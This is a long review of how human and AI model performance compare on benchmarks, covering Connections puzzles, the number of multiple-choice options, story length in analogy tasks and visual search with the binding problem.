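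To find out how much of this came from the false groups, the researchers swapped groups at random between puzzles. Every group kept its four words, so recognising it took the same knowledge, but it now appeared with groups that the setters had not chosen to clash with it. GPT-4 solved 68 of the new puzzles, compared with 7 of the originals, and found 33% of the groups, compared with 14%.

This is good evidence that overlap matters, since the number of words and the groups themselves stayed the same. But GPT-4 still failed on two thirds of the groups after most of the planted overlaps were gone, so being "fixated by red herrings" can't have been its main problem. Many groups require knowledge of British culture, such as the names of *Doctor Who* companions or professional snooker players. GPT-4 also made simpler errors. In one set of its answers, nearly 7% of the groups included a word that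 wasn't in the puzzle.

The researchers also built 494 much easier puzzles from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and GPT-4 solved 471 of them. That result is weaker evidence about overlap, because the researchers also replaced the trivia and wordplay with ordinary synonyms and categories.

Nobody gave the altered puzzles to people, so the experiment can't show whether overlap hurts models more than people. It might well hurt people more, since the setters chose the false groups to mislead human contestants. On the original puzzles, the contestants were 56 points ahead of GPT-4. If people would solve 90% of the puzzles without planted overlaps, their lead would grow to 76 points.

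### How the gap in Connections closed

Samadarshi and colleagues gave Connections puzzles to people and models under similar rules, with one attempt to place all 16 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of five models, solved 18% of 438 puzzles. On a sample of 50 puzzles, five regular players solved over 60% and Claude solved 20%.

Twelve novices found an average of 1.37 groups per puzzle on 100 puzzles, against 1.52 for Claude on the same puzzles, although the novices solved slightly more puzzles completely. So in 2024 Connections was hard for models and for people who had hardly played it, but much easier for regular players. Both groups of players were friends and acquaintances of the researchers, so the exact figures may not hold for other people, but the difference between novices and regular players is large.

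Overlap didn't cause all of the models' failures here either. They did best on groups linked by meaning, such as synonyms, and worst on groups that combine meaning with the form of a word. One such group was *book*, *gram*, *in* and *tube*, the endings of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube. A solver who doesn't think of that link will miss the group whether or not its words also fit elsewhere.

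Another comparison from 2024 found a similar gap on a single try, with people solving 39% of puzzles and the best model 11%. But late that year, OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, solved 72% to 87% of Connections puzzles. That is higher than the roughly 60% that the regular players solved, though this is only a rough comparison because the puzzles were different.

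The improvement fits the way overlap works, because a solver can discover a wrong group by trying to sort the remaining words. In the puzzle about "digs", a solver who picks the social-media group has 12 words left. Among them, *equity*, *options* and *stocks* lack a fourth, as do *lemmings*, *puppets* and *sheep*, while *apartment* and *shovels* have no group. A model that writes down its first idea never makes this check, but one that reasons at length can go back and try again. Samadarshi and colleagues had suggested that models would do better if they explored several solutions rather than accepting the first. Overlapping groups did separate the models of 2023 and early 2024 from experienced players, but they measured, at least in part, whether the solver went back to check.

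## Do people stay as accurate when options are added?

Adding one or two wrong options to an exam question usually lowers people's scores by only a few points, about as much as fewer lucky guesses would explain. But this evidence comes from questions with few options, and many of the wrong ones are rarely chosen. Hardly any studies have tested people on ten or more plausible options. MMMU-Pro expanded its questions from four options to ten and reports human scores for both versions, but nobody took the ten-option test.

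### Three, four or five options

Exam researchers have studied the number of options since the 1920s, partly because wrong options take time to write and to read. Michael Rodriguez's *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items* (2005) combined the results of 80 years of this research. According to Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed's *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (2009), cutting the options from four to three raised the share of right answers by 4 percentage points. Lucky guesses alone could produce a rise of that size. Removing one of four options raises a guesser's chance of being right from 25% to 33%, so the average score would rise by about 4 points if half of the answers were guesses.

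Loudon and Macias-Muñoz (2018) report a better-controlled experiment, in a physiology course with 662 students, in *Item statistics derived from three-option versions of multiple-choice questions*. They made three versions of each exam, and the same question had three, four or five options depending on the version. They dropped options without knowing which ones students would find tempting. Across 138 questions, students scored 84% with three options, 82% with four and 80% with five.

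After correction for chance, those scores are 76%, 76% and 75%, so the extra options lowered the students' scores almost entirely by reducing lucky guesses. A solver that either knows the answer or guesses, and scores 84% with three options, would score 81% with five. The score would be about 75% under the bell-curve account and 72% with equal rivals. On the harder half of the questions, the students' scores dropped from 74% with three options to 69% with five, but the corrected score was 61% for both.

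*A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* describes a similar experiment on 150 listening questions, with at least 250 people per conversation in each condition. Scores fell from 57% with four options to 54% with five, but the score corrected for guessing stayed at about 43%.

Adding options sometimes appears to lower people's scores by more than guessing predicts. In *Fixed or mixed*, a study of tests from a fetal-monitoring course, the average score was 70.8% with three options and 63.8% with four. If the groups were equally able, that is about twice the predicted drop. *More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993) found that psychology students did better with three options than with four even after correction for chance, although the two groups took the course in different semesters.

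Two medical studies found smaller changes in scores than guessing predicts. Chen, Harman and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items*, examined two American exams for doctors training in branches of anaesthesiology. Doctors scored 2 points higher with three options than with four on the critical care exam, and the same on the paediatric one. Different doctors took the exams in 2019 and 2020. Al-lawama and Kumwenda (2023), in *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions*, randomly assigned final-year medical students in Jordan to three or five options and found a difference of about 2 points.

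| Test | Options | Score, fewer options | Score, more options | Corrected, fewer | Corrected, more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physiology | 3 and 5 | 84% | 80% | 76% | 75% |
| Listening | 4 and 5 | 57% | 54% | 43% | 43% |
| Fetal monitoring | 3 and 4 | 70.8% | 63.8% | 56% | 52% |
| Critical care | 3 and 4 | 67.7% | 65.7% | 52% | 54% |
| Paediatric anaesthesiology | 3 and 4 | 71.7% | 71.8% | 58% | 62% |
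| Paediatrics (Jordan) | 3 and 5 | 75% | 73% | 63% | 66% |

People probably didn't do better with more options in the last three rows, even though their scores corrected for guessing are higher. In those studies, the researchers or examiners removed the options they judged weakest, so the longer lists contained options that few people would have picked even when guessing. The correction therefore subtracts too little from scores on the longer lists.

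### Most extra options tempt almost nobody

Exam researchers call a wrong option that almost no one chooses a *non-functioning distractor*, often setting the threshold at 5% of test-takers. Tarrant and colleagues looked for them in 514 four-option questions from nursing exams in Hong Kong. They also counted an option as non-functioning if strong students chose it at least as often as weak ones. Only 13.8% of the questions had three functioning distractors, and 12.3% had none. Ten percent of the wrong options were never chosen.

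The difference between the two anaesthesiology exams fits this explanation. In the paediatric exam, where removing an option did not change scores, 29% of the questions had an option that no doctor had chosen, compared with only 9% in the critical care exam, where scores rose by 2 points. For many of the paediatric questions, going from four options to three therefore made no practical difference.

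Rodriguez concluded that question writers usually can't think of more than two good wrong options. He wrote that using more "typically results in implausible distractors", as quoted in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?*

The 5% threshold exaggerates the problem on easy questions, however. If 94% of students answer correctly, the remaining 6% can't supply 5% each to three wrong options, however well someone wrote them. Chen, Harman and colleagues therefore also used a threshold that depends on the question:

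threshold = 0.1 × (1 − share of correct answers)

A distractor then counts as functioning if it attracts at least a tenth of the people who got the question wrong, which is 2% of all test-takers when 80% answer correctly. With this rule, the share of non-functioning distractors in the four-option exams fell from 51% to 36% for critical care and from 63% to 45% for paediatric anaesthesiology, which is still high for questions written by professionals.

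Wrong options lower accuracy more when they are more tempting. In the physiology experiment, removing two options raised scores more on questions where those two had been the popular wrong answers. On one question that Loudon and Macias-Muñoz show in detail, 78% of students answered correctly with three options and 64% with five. Even after correction for lucky guesses, the score fell from 67% to 55%. The average across 138 questions was flat, but it probably wouldn't have been if all the questions had been like this one.

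Some evidence also suggests that people use the options for more than lucky guesses. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which students did better on five-option questions than when they wrote their own answers, and random guessing could not explain the whole difference. Those students were seeing the questions for the second time, which may have helped. But students who don't simply know the answer can still do better than guess if they recognise it or rule out the alternatives, and well-chosen distractors could make both harder.

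An option that no person chooses can still be useful to a benchmark designer if it fools models, since it lowers their scores without lowering people's. Exam research can't identify such options, because it records only what people choose. Its findings do imply that human scores can easily stay flat when the added options are weak, and that a fair test of strong options has to include people.

Studies of longer lists give mixed results. Some medical exams use *extended matching*, in which several questions share a long list of answers. Mee and colleagues report that longer lists made these questions harder and slower to answer. *Item format statistics and readability of extended matching questions* found that students scored only slightly lower on questions with eight options than on other question types that averaged five, but the different formats were tested with different questions.

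### Nobody took the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro

*MMMU-Pro* is a harder version of MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images such as charts, maps and chemical structures. Its makers removed questions that text-only models could often answer, then raised the usual number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o proposed the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed them twice. Unlike MMLU-Pro, *MMMU-Pro* reports model scores on the same questions with four options and with ten, so it comes much closer to isolating the effect of adding options.

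The table includes some of those scores and the middle of three estimates for human experts. The corrected values use the published chance levels of 24.9% and 12.8%, which account for questions with fewer options than usual.

| Solver | 4 options | 10 options | Corrected, 4 | Corrected, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (middle estimate) | 82.1% | 80.8% | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 54.0% | 53% | 47% |
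| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 55.0% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3% | 39.9% | 40% | 31% |

The longer list appears to lower accuracy by 9 to 15 points for models and about one point for people. The gap between GPT-4o and the experts grows from 17 points to 27, or from 23 to 31 after correction. About half of GPT-4o's loss comes from fewer lucky guesses, since a solver that either knows the answer or guesses at random would have dropped to 59%. The rest suggests that the new options drew the model away from correct answers.

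The human figure for ten options, however, is an estimate. A new test of experts would have been expensive, so the MMMU-Pro team reused the answers that 90 experts had given to the original questions, 577 of which are in MMMU-Pro. The team kept each answer for which the expert had written out the working. It treated the rest as guesses and replaced them with an estimate of how many would be right with ten options.

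For the middle estimate, the experts originally had 474 of the 577 questions right, 462 of them with working. Another 45 answers had no working, and 12 of those were right. The team reduced the 12 to 4, which gives 466 correct answers, or 80.8%. The entire human "fall" is therefore eight answers. (The published formula multiplies the 45 answers by the proportion that lacked working, about 8%, and not by the chance level of about 13%. Using the chance level would have credited about two more.)

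This method could not have produced a large fall. Even if all 45 answers without working had become wrong, the score would still have been 80.1%, because the other 462 right answers were assumed to stay right. The method would give the same result whether the six new options were absurd or extremely tempting.

The assumption that people stay as accurate when options are added is reasonable for some questions. An engineer who has calculated a current of 2.4 amps will look for 2.4 amps, and six more numbers shouldn't matter much. The assumption is less convincing for a question about the meaning of a painting, where an expert may choose the best of four interpretations and would have to think again if a closer one appeared. MMMU-Pro found that models often chose the closest answer and went wrong when more options were similar. Experts may do the same less often, but nobody checked whether they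 do.

With ten options, GPT-4o's odds of a right answer fell by 36%. If the experts' odds fell by the same proportion, their accuracy would drop from 82% to about 75%, and the gap would grow by only 3 points instead of 9. This calculation is hypothetical, but it shows how much of the reported widening depends on the untested assumption that experts would stay at 82%.

The four-option scores are more informative because people answered those questions, and they put experts roughly 17 points ahead of GPT-4o. The ten-option estimate shows at most how well experts would do if the new distractors fooled none of those who had worked out the answer. *MMMU-Pro* acknowledges that its approximation may bias the human scores. It uses the same 80.8% for a version that shows the whole question in a screenshot or photo, although no expert took that version either. The model scores date from 2024, so they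 don't show how current systems handle the extra options.

### When the stories got longer, people's scores fell too

In *ANALOBENCH*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested people on harder versions of a task, but they made the candidate stories longer and kept the number of candidates at four. The solver reads a story and picks the candidate most analogous to it. For "You can't pour from an empty cup", a right answer is "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". GPT-4 expanded these one-sentence stories into versions of about 10 and 30 sentences.

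| Solver | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 60.7% |
| Human-model gap | 6.9 points | 6.0 points | 12.6 points |

Lengthening the stories from 1 sentence to 10 lowered people's scores by 24 points and GPT-4's by 23. The gap widened only with the longest stories, where people's scores stopped falling. People who took the test reported that 30 sentences were easier than 10 because the added details helped them tell the stories apart. Ye and colleagues write that people can identify analogies between even the longest stories "with relative ease", which overstates the result, since people got more than a quarter of them wrong.

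The human scores come from small samples, with 50 items for each of the two shorter lengths and 30 for the longest. A score of 22 out of 30 is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 56% to 86%, a range that includes GPT-4's 60.7%. The scores also reflect group answers rather than individual ones, because three people answered separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled on one answer. GPT-4 had no chance to do this.

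The gap looks very different when people and GPT-4 are compared on the same items. Ye and colleagues separately tested GPT-4 on only the items that people had answered correctly. With the longest stories, it got 5 out of 22 right, or 22.7%. Even if it had got the other eight items right, it would have scored 13 out of 30, or 43%, which is 30 points behind people. The paper's introduction gives a different gap, 28.8 points. Those 30 items may have been unusually hard for GPT-4, or the two tests may have differed in some detail. Either way, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

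AnaloBench also has a task in which the solver must find the ten most analogous stories among 200. GPT-4 Turbo did clearly better than random selection with one-sentence stories, but neither it nor Claude did much better than random with longer ones. Ye and colleagues did not give this task to people because they considered the reading load too great. That is understandable for 200 stories of 30 sentences each, which total about 110,000 tokens. But the one-sentence version has only about 4,000 tokens, which a person could read in perhaps a quarter of an hour. Testing people on that version would have been practical, and it would have allowed a comparison between people and models on a list of 200.

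### How many people, and under what conditions?

WinoGAViL gave people longer lists, but only on items that earlier solvers had largely agreed on. To find out whether long lists are harder only for models, researchers would need to test people on items that weren't selected for agreement. The result would depend on several choices in the test's design.

Whether people stay as accurate when options are added may depend on how much time they have. In the Jordanian study, each extra option took students about 7 seconds, while the fifth option in the listening test added only about 2. At those rates, going from four options to ten would add between 12 and 42 seconds to each question, and going to a hundred would add between 3 and 11 minutes. A strict time limit could therefore make people's accuracy fall sharply on a long list even if they could judge every option correctly. A generous limit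 might preserve their accuracy but exhaust them. Reporting response times along with scores would show how much longer people took to stay as accurate.

Motivation also matters. The physiology exams counted towards students' grades. The Jordanian students volunteered for an unsupervised online test during a lockdown, and only 53 of the 84 who had agreed to take part finished it. Mee and colleagues question whether results from such low-stakes studies apply to real exams. The same doubt applies to benchmarks, since a paid participant with a hundred sentences to check has less reason to persist than a student whose grade depends on the result.

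The choice of experts can change the gap more than the number of options does. MMMU-Pro's low, middle and high estimates of human expert accuracy with four options are 75.4%, 82.1% and 88.6%. That 13-point range is larger than the 11 points GPT-4o lost when options were added. Reasoning step by step also changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score more than the extra options did. With ten options, it scored 42.7% when it answered directly and 55.0% when it reasoned. The score with reasoning is the fairer comparison because the experts had to write out their working.

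Small samples can make people look unaffected by longer lists. The Jordanian study found no significant difference between three options and five, but with 23 and 30 students, its estimate is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so it could easily have missed a real drop of 5 points. The human baseline for SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice trick questions about everyday situations, comes from only nine people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of nine people is also uncertain by about 8 points either way. If the nine were split into two groups to compare short and long lists, the difference between the groups would be twice as uncertain.

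The design of the physiology experiment would work better than testing the same nine people on more questions. More questions wouldn't solve the problem, because all nine people might be unusually good or careful. In the physiology design, each person would see some questions with four options and others with ten, and different people would see different versions of the same question. Detecting a drop from 82% to 77% with reasonable confidence would take about 1,000 answers for each list length, for example from 100 people who each answered ten questions at each length. It would take somewhat more if some people were much better than others. This would be a modest expense for a benchmark that has already paid experts to write and check thousands of options.

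## What does visual search show about set size in people and models?

Visual search is a long-established psychology experiment that compares an easy and a hard search for a target among the same number of objects. In the easy search, the target has a colour of its own, and adding objects barely affects people or models, even with 256 objects. In the hard search, only a combination of properties distinguishes the target, and extra objects make the task harder for both. People mostly take longer, while older and smaller models make many more errors. Some newer models stay accurate but write more reasoning.

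### Finding one red circle

In a visual search experiment, people look for a target among N objects and usually press a key to show whether it is there. Suppose the target is a red circle and N is 16. In *feature search*, a single property distinguishes the target, so the display might contain one red circle and 15 green circles. In *conjunction search*, only a combination of properties distinguishes it. The display might contain one red circle, 8 red squares and 7 green circles, so neither color nor shape alone is enough to identify the target.

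In feature search, people respond almost as quickly with many objects as with few. In conjunction search, they take longer as N grows. The *search slope* is the extra time per object:

slope = (response time with more objects − response time with fewer) / (number of objects added)

In *Measuring the Performance of Attention Networks with the Dalhousie Computerized Attention Battery*, people took 619 milliseconds in feature search with 6 objects and 634 with 18, a slope of 1.25 milliseconds per object. In conjunction search the slope was 46 to 51 milliseconds per object, so twelve more objects added over half a second.

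One explanation is that people check objects one at a time and stop when they find the target. With 16 objects, they would check 8.5 on average when the target is there and all 16 when it isn't. The slope should therefore be about twice as steep when the target is absent. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* describes roughly that pattern in a standard set of human data and notes that people miss more targets as displays grow, so their accuracy isn't perfectly flat.

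But conjunction slopes vary a great deal. *Impact of active and latent concerns about COVID-19 on attention* found a conjunction slope of 82 milliseconds per object, compared with 6.5 for feature search. In *Visual Search Revived*, Wolfe (2016) defends slopes as evidence about how people search but warns against using them simply to label a search "serial" or "parallel".

### Why conjunction search should be harder for models

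The *binding problem* is the difficulty of keeping track of which colour belongs to which shape. A visual system could avoid it with a separate code for every combination, such as "red circle", but six colours and six shapes would need 36 codes. Separate codes for colours and shapes need only 12, and anything the system learns about red objects applies to red objects of every shape. But when the system processes many objects at once, the codes for red, green, circle and square are all active, and the system can lose track of which ones belong to the same object.

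A solver that registered only which colours and shapes were present would register the same four features in the conjunction display above with or without the red circle. In the feature display, it would register red only if the target was present. A solver that can't bind colours to shapes should therefore do well at feature search with any number of objects, but do worse at conjunction search as more objects create more chances for wrong pairings.

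People mostly avoid mixing up the features of different objects by attending to one object at a time. When they have to respond very quickly, they sometimes report combinations that aren't there, such as a red square in a picture of a green square and a red circle. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, proposed that models fail for the same reason.

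The researchers tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on displays with 4 to 50 distractors. In the three-dimensional version, the target was a red sphere, placed among green spheres for feature search and among green spheres and red cubes for conjunction search. In the flat version, the target was a green circle among red circles for feature search and a green L among red Ls and green Ts for conjunction search. The researchers made 1,000 images for each of the four tasks, and half of the images contained a target.

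All four models were perfect at feature search, regardless of the number of distractors. In conjunction search, they scored about 90% with 5 objects, and their accuracy dropped substantially as objects were added, which the binding problem predicts. The two-dimensional version is weaker evidence because its conjunction task also replaced circles with letters, which may be harder to tell apart. The three-dimensional version kept the same target and gave a similar result.

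Campbell and colleagues also varied how often objects shared properties. In one task, models described scenes of up to 15 objects. Some scenes contained many sets such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, where a model that confuses the pairings might report a yellow X. Models made the most errors in the scenes with the most sets of this kind, so the number of objects wasn't the only cause. The researchers did not test people on any of the search displays, so their results don't show how the models' drop in performance compares with people's.

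### A control at the same set size

Visual search has two advantages over the lists of options in earlier sections. The first is that the chance level doesn't change with the number of objects. When the question is whether a target is present, and it is present half the time, a guesser scores 50% with either 4 objects or 256, so a drop in accuracy can't come from fewer lucky guesses.

The second is that feature search serves as a control. A feature display with 32 objects is as crowded as a conjunction display with 32, and the image is the same size. If a model does well on the first and badly on the second, neither crowding nor the length of the input can explain the difference. The cost of conjunction can therefore be measured at each set size:

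conjunction cost = feature-search accuracy − conjunction-search accuracy

With text, researchers had to add irrelevant padding to separate the effect of length from the effect of extra candidates. Most models divide an image of a given size into a fixed number of patches, so adding objects doesn't lengthen the input.

A model can find a red object without seeing its shape clearly, so perfect colour search doesn't show that the model could make out the shapes in a crowded conjunction display. A search for a unique shape, with the same number of objects, is a better control than colour search.

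### Newer models use more tokens instead of making errors

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, measured models' accuracy and the number of reasoning tokens they produced, which served as a counterpart of human response time. The target was a red T, among black Ts in one task and among red Ls and black Ts in the other. The displays had 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters, with 25 displays for each combination of task, set size and target presence.

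Every model was perfect at feature search at every set size. The table shows the results for conjunction search. The slope is the number of extra reasoning tokens a model used for each added letter when the target was present.

| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters | Token slope |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | no separate reasoning |
| o4-mini | 54% | no clear rise |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 90% | no separate reasoning |
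| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 5.0 |

With 32 letters, accuracy was 50 points lower for GPT-4o when the target was defined by a conjunction of features rather than a single feature, and 2 points lower for the strongest models. Each accuracy figure comes from only 50 displays, so 98% means one error, and the 8-point difference between the two versions of Sonnet is four errors. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

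Nearly all the errors were missed targets, so GPT-4o's 50% means it answered "no" to almost every display, whether or not the red T was there. Under the independent-traps account, each distractor has a small chance of being mistaken for the target, so there would be many false reports of a target. GPT-4o may have been unable to tell the letters apart and answered "no" by default.

Wick blurred the crowded displays to check whether small letters were the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still found the target when the letters were smears a few pixels wide. GPT-5.5 used at least as many tokens on sharp displays as on slightly blurred ones, so its extra reasoning was not mainly spent making out the letters. Wick did not run this test on GPT-4o and o4-mini, so poor resolution could still explain their failures.

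For people, Wick used published data from 2010, with 75,910 trials from 9 or 10 participants. The participants were right about 98% of the time in both kinds of search. In conjunction search, each extra object added 9.2 milliseconds to their response time when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. The people and the models saw different displays with different set sizes, so only the general shape of their results can be compared. GPT-5.5's token counts followed human response times fairly closely (a correlation of 0.73), but Claude Opus 4.8's did not (0.21).

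The models differed from people when the target was absent. GPT-5.5 used 5.0 extra tokens per letter to find a target but only 2.9 to rule one out, the reverse of the human pattern. Wick suggests that the model may have spent tokens confirming a target it had already found. The reversal did not hold in every task. In a search for a black T among black Ls, GPT-5.5 used 12.5 extra tokens per letter when the target was absent and 3.8 when it was present, a ratio of 3.3. The ratio in the human conjunction data is similar, at 2.8.

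Claude Opus 4.8 made no errors in the same T-and-L task and wrote only three or four tokens at any set size. A model can therefore pick out one arrangement of strokes among 32 letters without any visible step-by-step search, though this doesn't mean that it has solved the binding problem in general.

Another of Wick's tasks produced errors that binding can't easily explain, because the task involves only one property. When asked whether there was a tilted bar among vertical ones, Claude Opus 4.8 reported tilted bars that weren't there, and was right on only 51 of 100 displays in which every bar was vertical. GPT-5.5 got all 100 right but used a median of 241 tokens, against 69 when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. Its token use suggests a difficulty that its accuracy doesn't show.

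### 1,250 people and three models on the same images

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave people and models identical images, so their study is the best direct comparison. The target was always a solid yellow square, or a solid yellow cube in the three-dimensional version. They used set sizes of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 in nine conditions, with 6,300 images in total.

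The 1,250 participants each judged 126 images at their own pace and learned after each one whether they were right. The three models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B, are all fairly small Google models. They answered with a single digit, without reasoning first or getting feedback. The table describes the distractors in a flat display of 128 objects, counting the target, and gives the models' average results.

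| Distractors | Models' errors |
|---|---|
| 127 blue circles | under 5% at every set size |
| 127 blue squares | under 5% at every set size |
| 64 blue squares, 63 blue circles | under 5% at every set size |
| 127 yellow circles | few, with a moderate rise in 3D |
| 64 yellow circles, 63 blue circles | few, with a moderate rise in 3D |
| 127 textured yellow squares | missed about half of the targets at 256 |
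| 64 yellow circles, 63 blue squares | over 50% on target-absent displays at 256 |
| 43 blue squares, 42 yellow circles, 42 blue circles | up to 40–50% at large set sizes |
| 43 blue squares, 42 yellow circles, 42 textured yellow squares | up to 40–50% at large set sizes |

The first six rows are feature searches and the last three are conjunction searches. The rows with only circles as distractors are a stricter control than Campbell and colleagues' colour search. In flat displays, the models could find a square among up to 255 circles, so they could make out the shapes. The models made many more errors when the distractors included both squares of the wrong colour and circles of the right colour. This is good evidence that the difficulty, at least for these models, was combining colour and shape.

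The textured squares don't fit that explanation, because the target's solid surface is a single property that no other object has. People also found this the hardest of the feature searches. Some properties are difficult to see, so a feature search is a useful control only if the property is easy to detect.

People's response times hardly changed with set size when the target had a unique colour. In every other condition, people took longer and made more errors as the number of objects increased. Across the 18 combinations of condition and display type (flat or three-dimensional), the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.91 with people's response times and 0.82 with people's error rates. Conditions that were hard for models were therefore mostly hard for people too. However, a rank correlation compares only the order of the conditions, so it doesn't show how far apart the models'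 and people's scores were.

Adding a third kind of distractor made the search harder for the models and easier for people. In the simplest conjunction search, a display of 128 contains 64 yellow circles, 63 blue squares and the target. Zhang and colleagues made another version that included blue circles but kept the total at 128. People probably ignored everything blue and searched only the yellow objects, which fell from 65 to 43, though the researchers didn't track where people looked. This is the clearest case in these experiments of difficulty that falls on models and not on people, and it comes from changing the mix of distractors, not their number.

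The models also tended to favor one answer when displays became complex. With the three kinds of distractor in the table's last row, shown as three-dimensional scenes, they missed up to 79% of targets but were almost always right when the target was absent. With the added blue circles, they tended to answer "present" instead. An error rate near 50% can therefore hide a strong preference for either answer, so results for present and absent targets need to be reported separately. People were slower on target-absent displays in all but the easiest searches, and more accurate on them, which suggests that they kept looking before deciding that the target was absent.

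These results don't cover the strongest current models. Zhang and colleagues tested up to 256 objects, but with small models that could not reason before answering. Wick's tests included stronger models but stopped at 32 objects. It is still unknown how well the best models would do with 256.

### What happens when people can't take longer?

People stay accurate in conjunction search partly because the display remains visible until they answer. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage by showing the display for only 3 seconds. Thirty people looked for a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, and chose which quarter of the picture contained it. Chance accuracy was 25% at every set size.

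The target differed from the distractors in colour, in shape, or only in its combination of the two. In the table, GPT-4o's last two scores are averages of its published results for the four quarters.

| Solver | Different colour | Different shape | Combination of colour and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 seconds | 98% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 56% | 41% |
| Human-model gap | 13 points | 8 points | 28 points |

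With limited time, people's accuracy also fell steeply. People scored 34 points lower when the target differed in shape than when it differed in colour, and GPT-4o scored about 29 points lower, so the gap narrowed. The gap widened only when the target was defined by a combination of colour and shape. The comparison somewhat favours people, because half of their displays had 16 distractors or fewer, while the models' displays had 0 to 99 and probably included a smaller share of easy ones.

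The researchers chose a limit of 3 seconds to make the task suitably difficult, so the human scores depend partly on that choice. The size of the human-model gap in conjunction search therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how long people had. Model scores similarly depend on reasoning. On the same displays, Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% without reasoning and 98% with it. Human time and model tokens can't be converted to a common unit, but a benchmark can report accuracy under several limits on each.

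The link between slower human responses and more model errors also appears outside visual search. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, asked people and models to find the odd one out among six geometric figures. Across 37 geometric concepts, model accuracy was lower where people took longer (correlation −0.73). In a counting task with up to eight shapes, making the shapes overlap slowed people down and slightly reduced their accuracy, but it reduced the models' accuracy much more. Giving each overlapping shape its own colour helped the models, perhaps because they could then name the shapes one by one.

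### Teaching a model to look at one object at a time

If models fail because they process many objects at once, training them to go through the objects one at a time should help. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. They first found that the model's internal representations were similar for objects that shared a colour or a shape. During a search, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a property with the target. The binding explanation predicts both findings.

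They then trained two versions on 2,000 displays of 50 objects with at most one target. One version answered directly, while the other first wrote down the position, colour and shape of each object. Both became almost perfect on displays with a single target. But when they added more copies of the target, which should make the search easier, only the version that listed objects stayed accurate. The direct version had apparently learned a pattern in the training displays instead of how to search.

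Listing objects also moved the model's attention away from the distractors and towards the target. This is the best evidence that looking at objects in turn can solve the binding problem for a model, though the model needed special training for each task. Listing also makes the model's answer longer as objects are added, much as people's searches take longer.

### Common-O compares small and large scenes without that control

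Common-O, a benchmark from Meta, uses pictures of household objects instead of coloured shapes. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) showed models two scenes and a list of objects and asked which objects appeared in both. An answer counted as correct only if it named every shared object and no others. In scenes of 3 to 7 objects, the best models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, scored 35%. On Common-O Complex, a harder set with 8 to 16 objects per scene, no model scored above about 1%, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0%.

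Part of this drop comes from requiring every object to be right, as with the bundle of ten sums. A model that got each object right 86% of the time would get a list of 7 entirely right 35% of the time and a list of 16 only 9% of the time, still well above 1%. The larger scenes are also all computer-generated, whereas 45% of the main set are real photographs, on which models generally did better. The researchers also shrank the images so that the shorter side was 384 pixels, which leaves little detail for each of 16 objects.

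Ross and colleagues included a control for the smaller scenes, asking whether a given object was in a single picture. GPT-4o was right 77% of the time, where chance was 50%. They conclude that models can perceive the objects but struggle to reason across scenes. That conclusion is doubtful for GPT-4o, since four independent judgements at 77% accuracy would all be right only about 36% of the time, and most items need more than four. It is better supported for PerceptionLM 8B, which scored 85% on single pictures and 2% on pairs. Even perfect accuracy on the smaller scenes would not show that a model could perceive the objects in a scene of 16.

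The only human figure in Common-O is an agreement rate of 84%, from four of the researchers, who labelled 100 randomly chosen examples, with at least two people labelling each. Two people can agree on a wrong answer, so this rate doesn't measure accuracy, and it isn't broken down by the number of objects. The models scored much lower on the larger scenes than on the smaller ones, but without human scores for both, we can't tell from Common-O whether the gap between people and models grew.

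## Do untypical items trouble models more than people?

Some untypical items trouble models far more than people, most clearly pictures of familiar things with a part added or removed. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used pictures such as a rabbit with four ears. People counted the altered parts almost as accurately as the usual ones, while the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 92% to 50%. The evidence is weaker for untypical items that have not been altered, such as penguins, because the studies of words and sentences did not give people and models the same choices.

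### People have a typicality effect too

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. In ratings she published in 1975, 209 English speakers scored 565 items in ten categories from 1 (most typical) to 7 (least typical). They rated robins and canaries as more typical birds than penguins and emus, and chairs and sofas as more typical furniture than clocks and vases. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) summarises related experiments in which people were faster to confirm that an item belonged to a category when the item was typical of it.

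Untypical items widen the gap between people and models only if models lose more accuracy on them than people do. Accuracy scores may not show the effect on people, who may answer correctly but more slowly, as in visual search.

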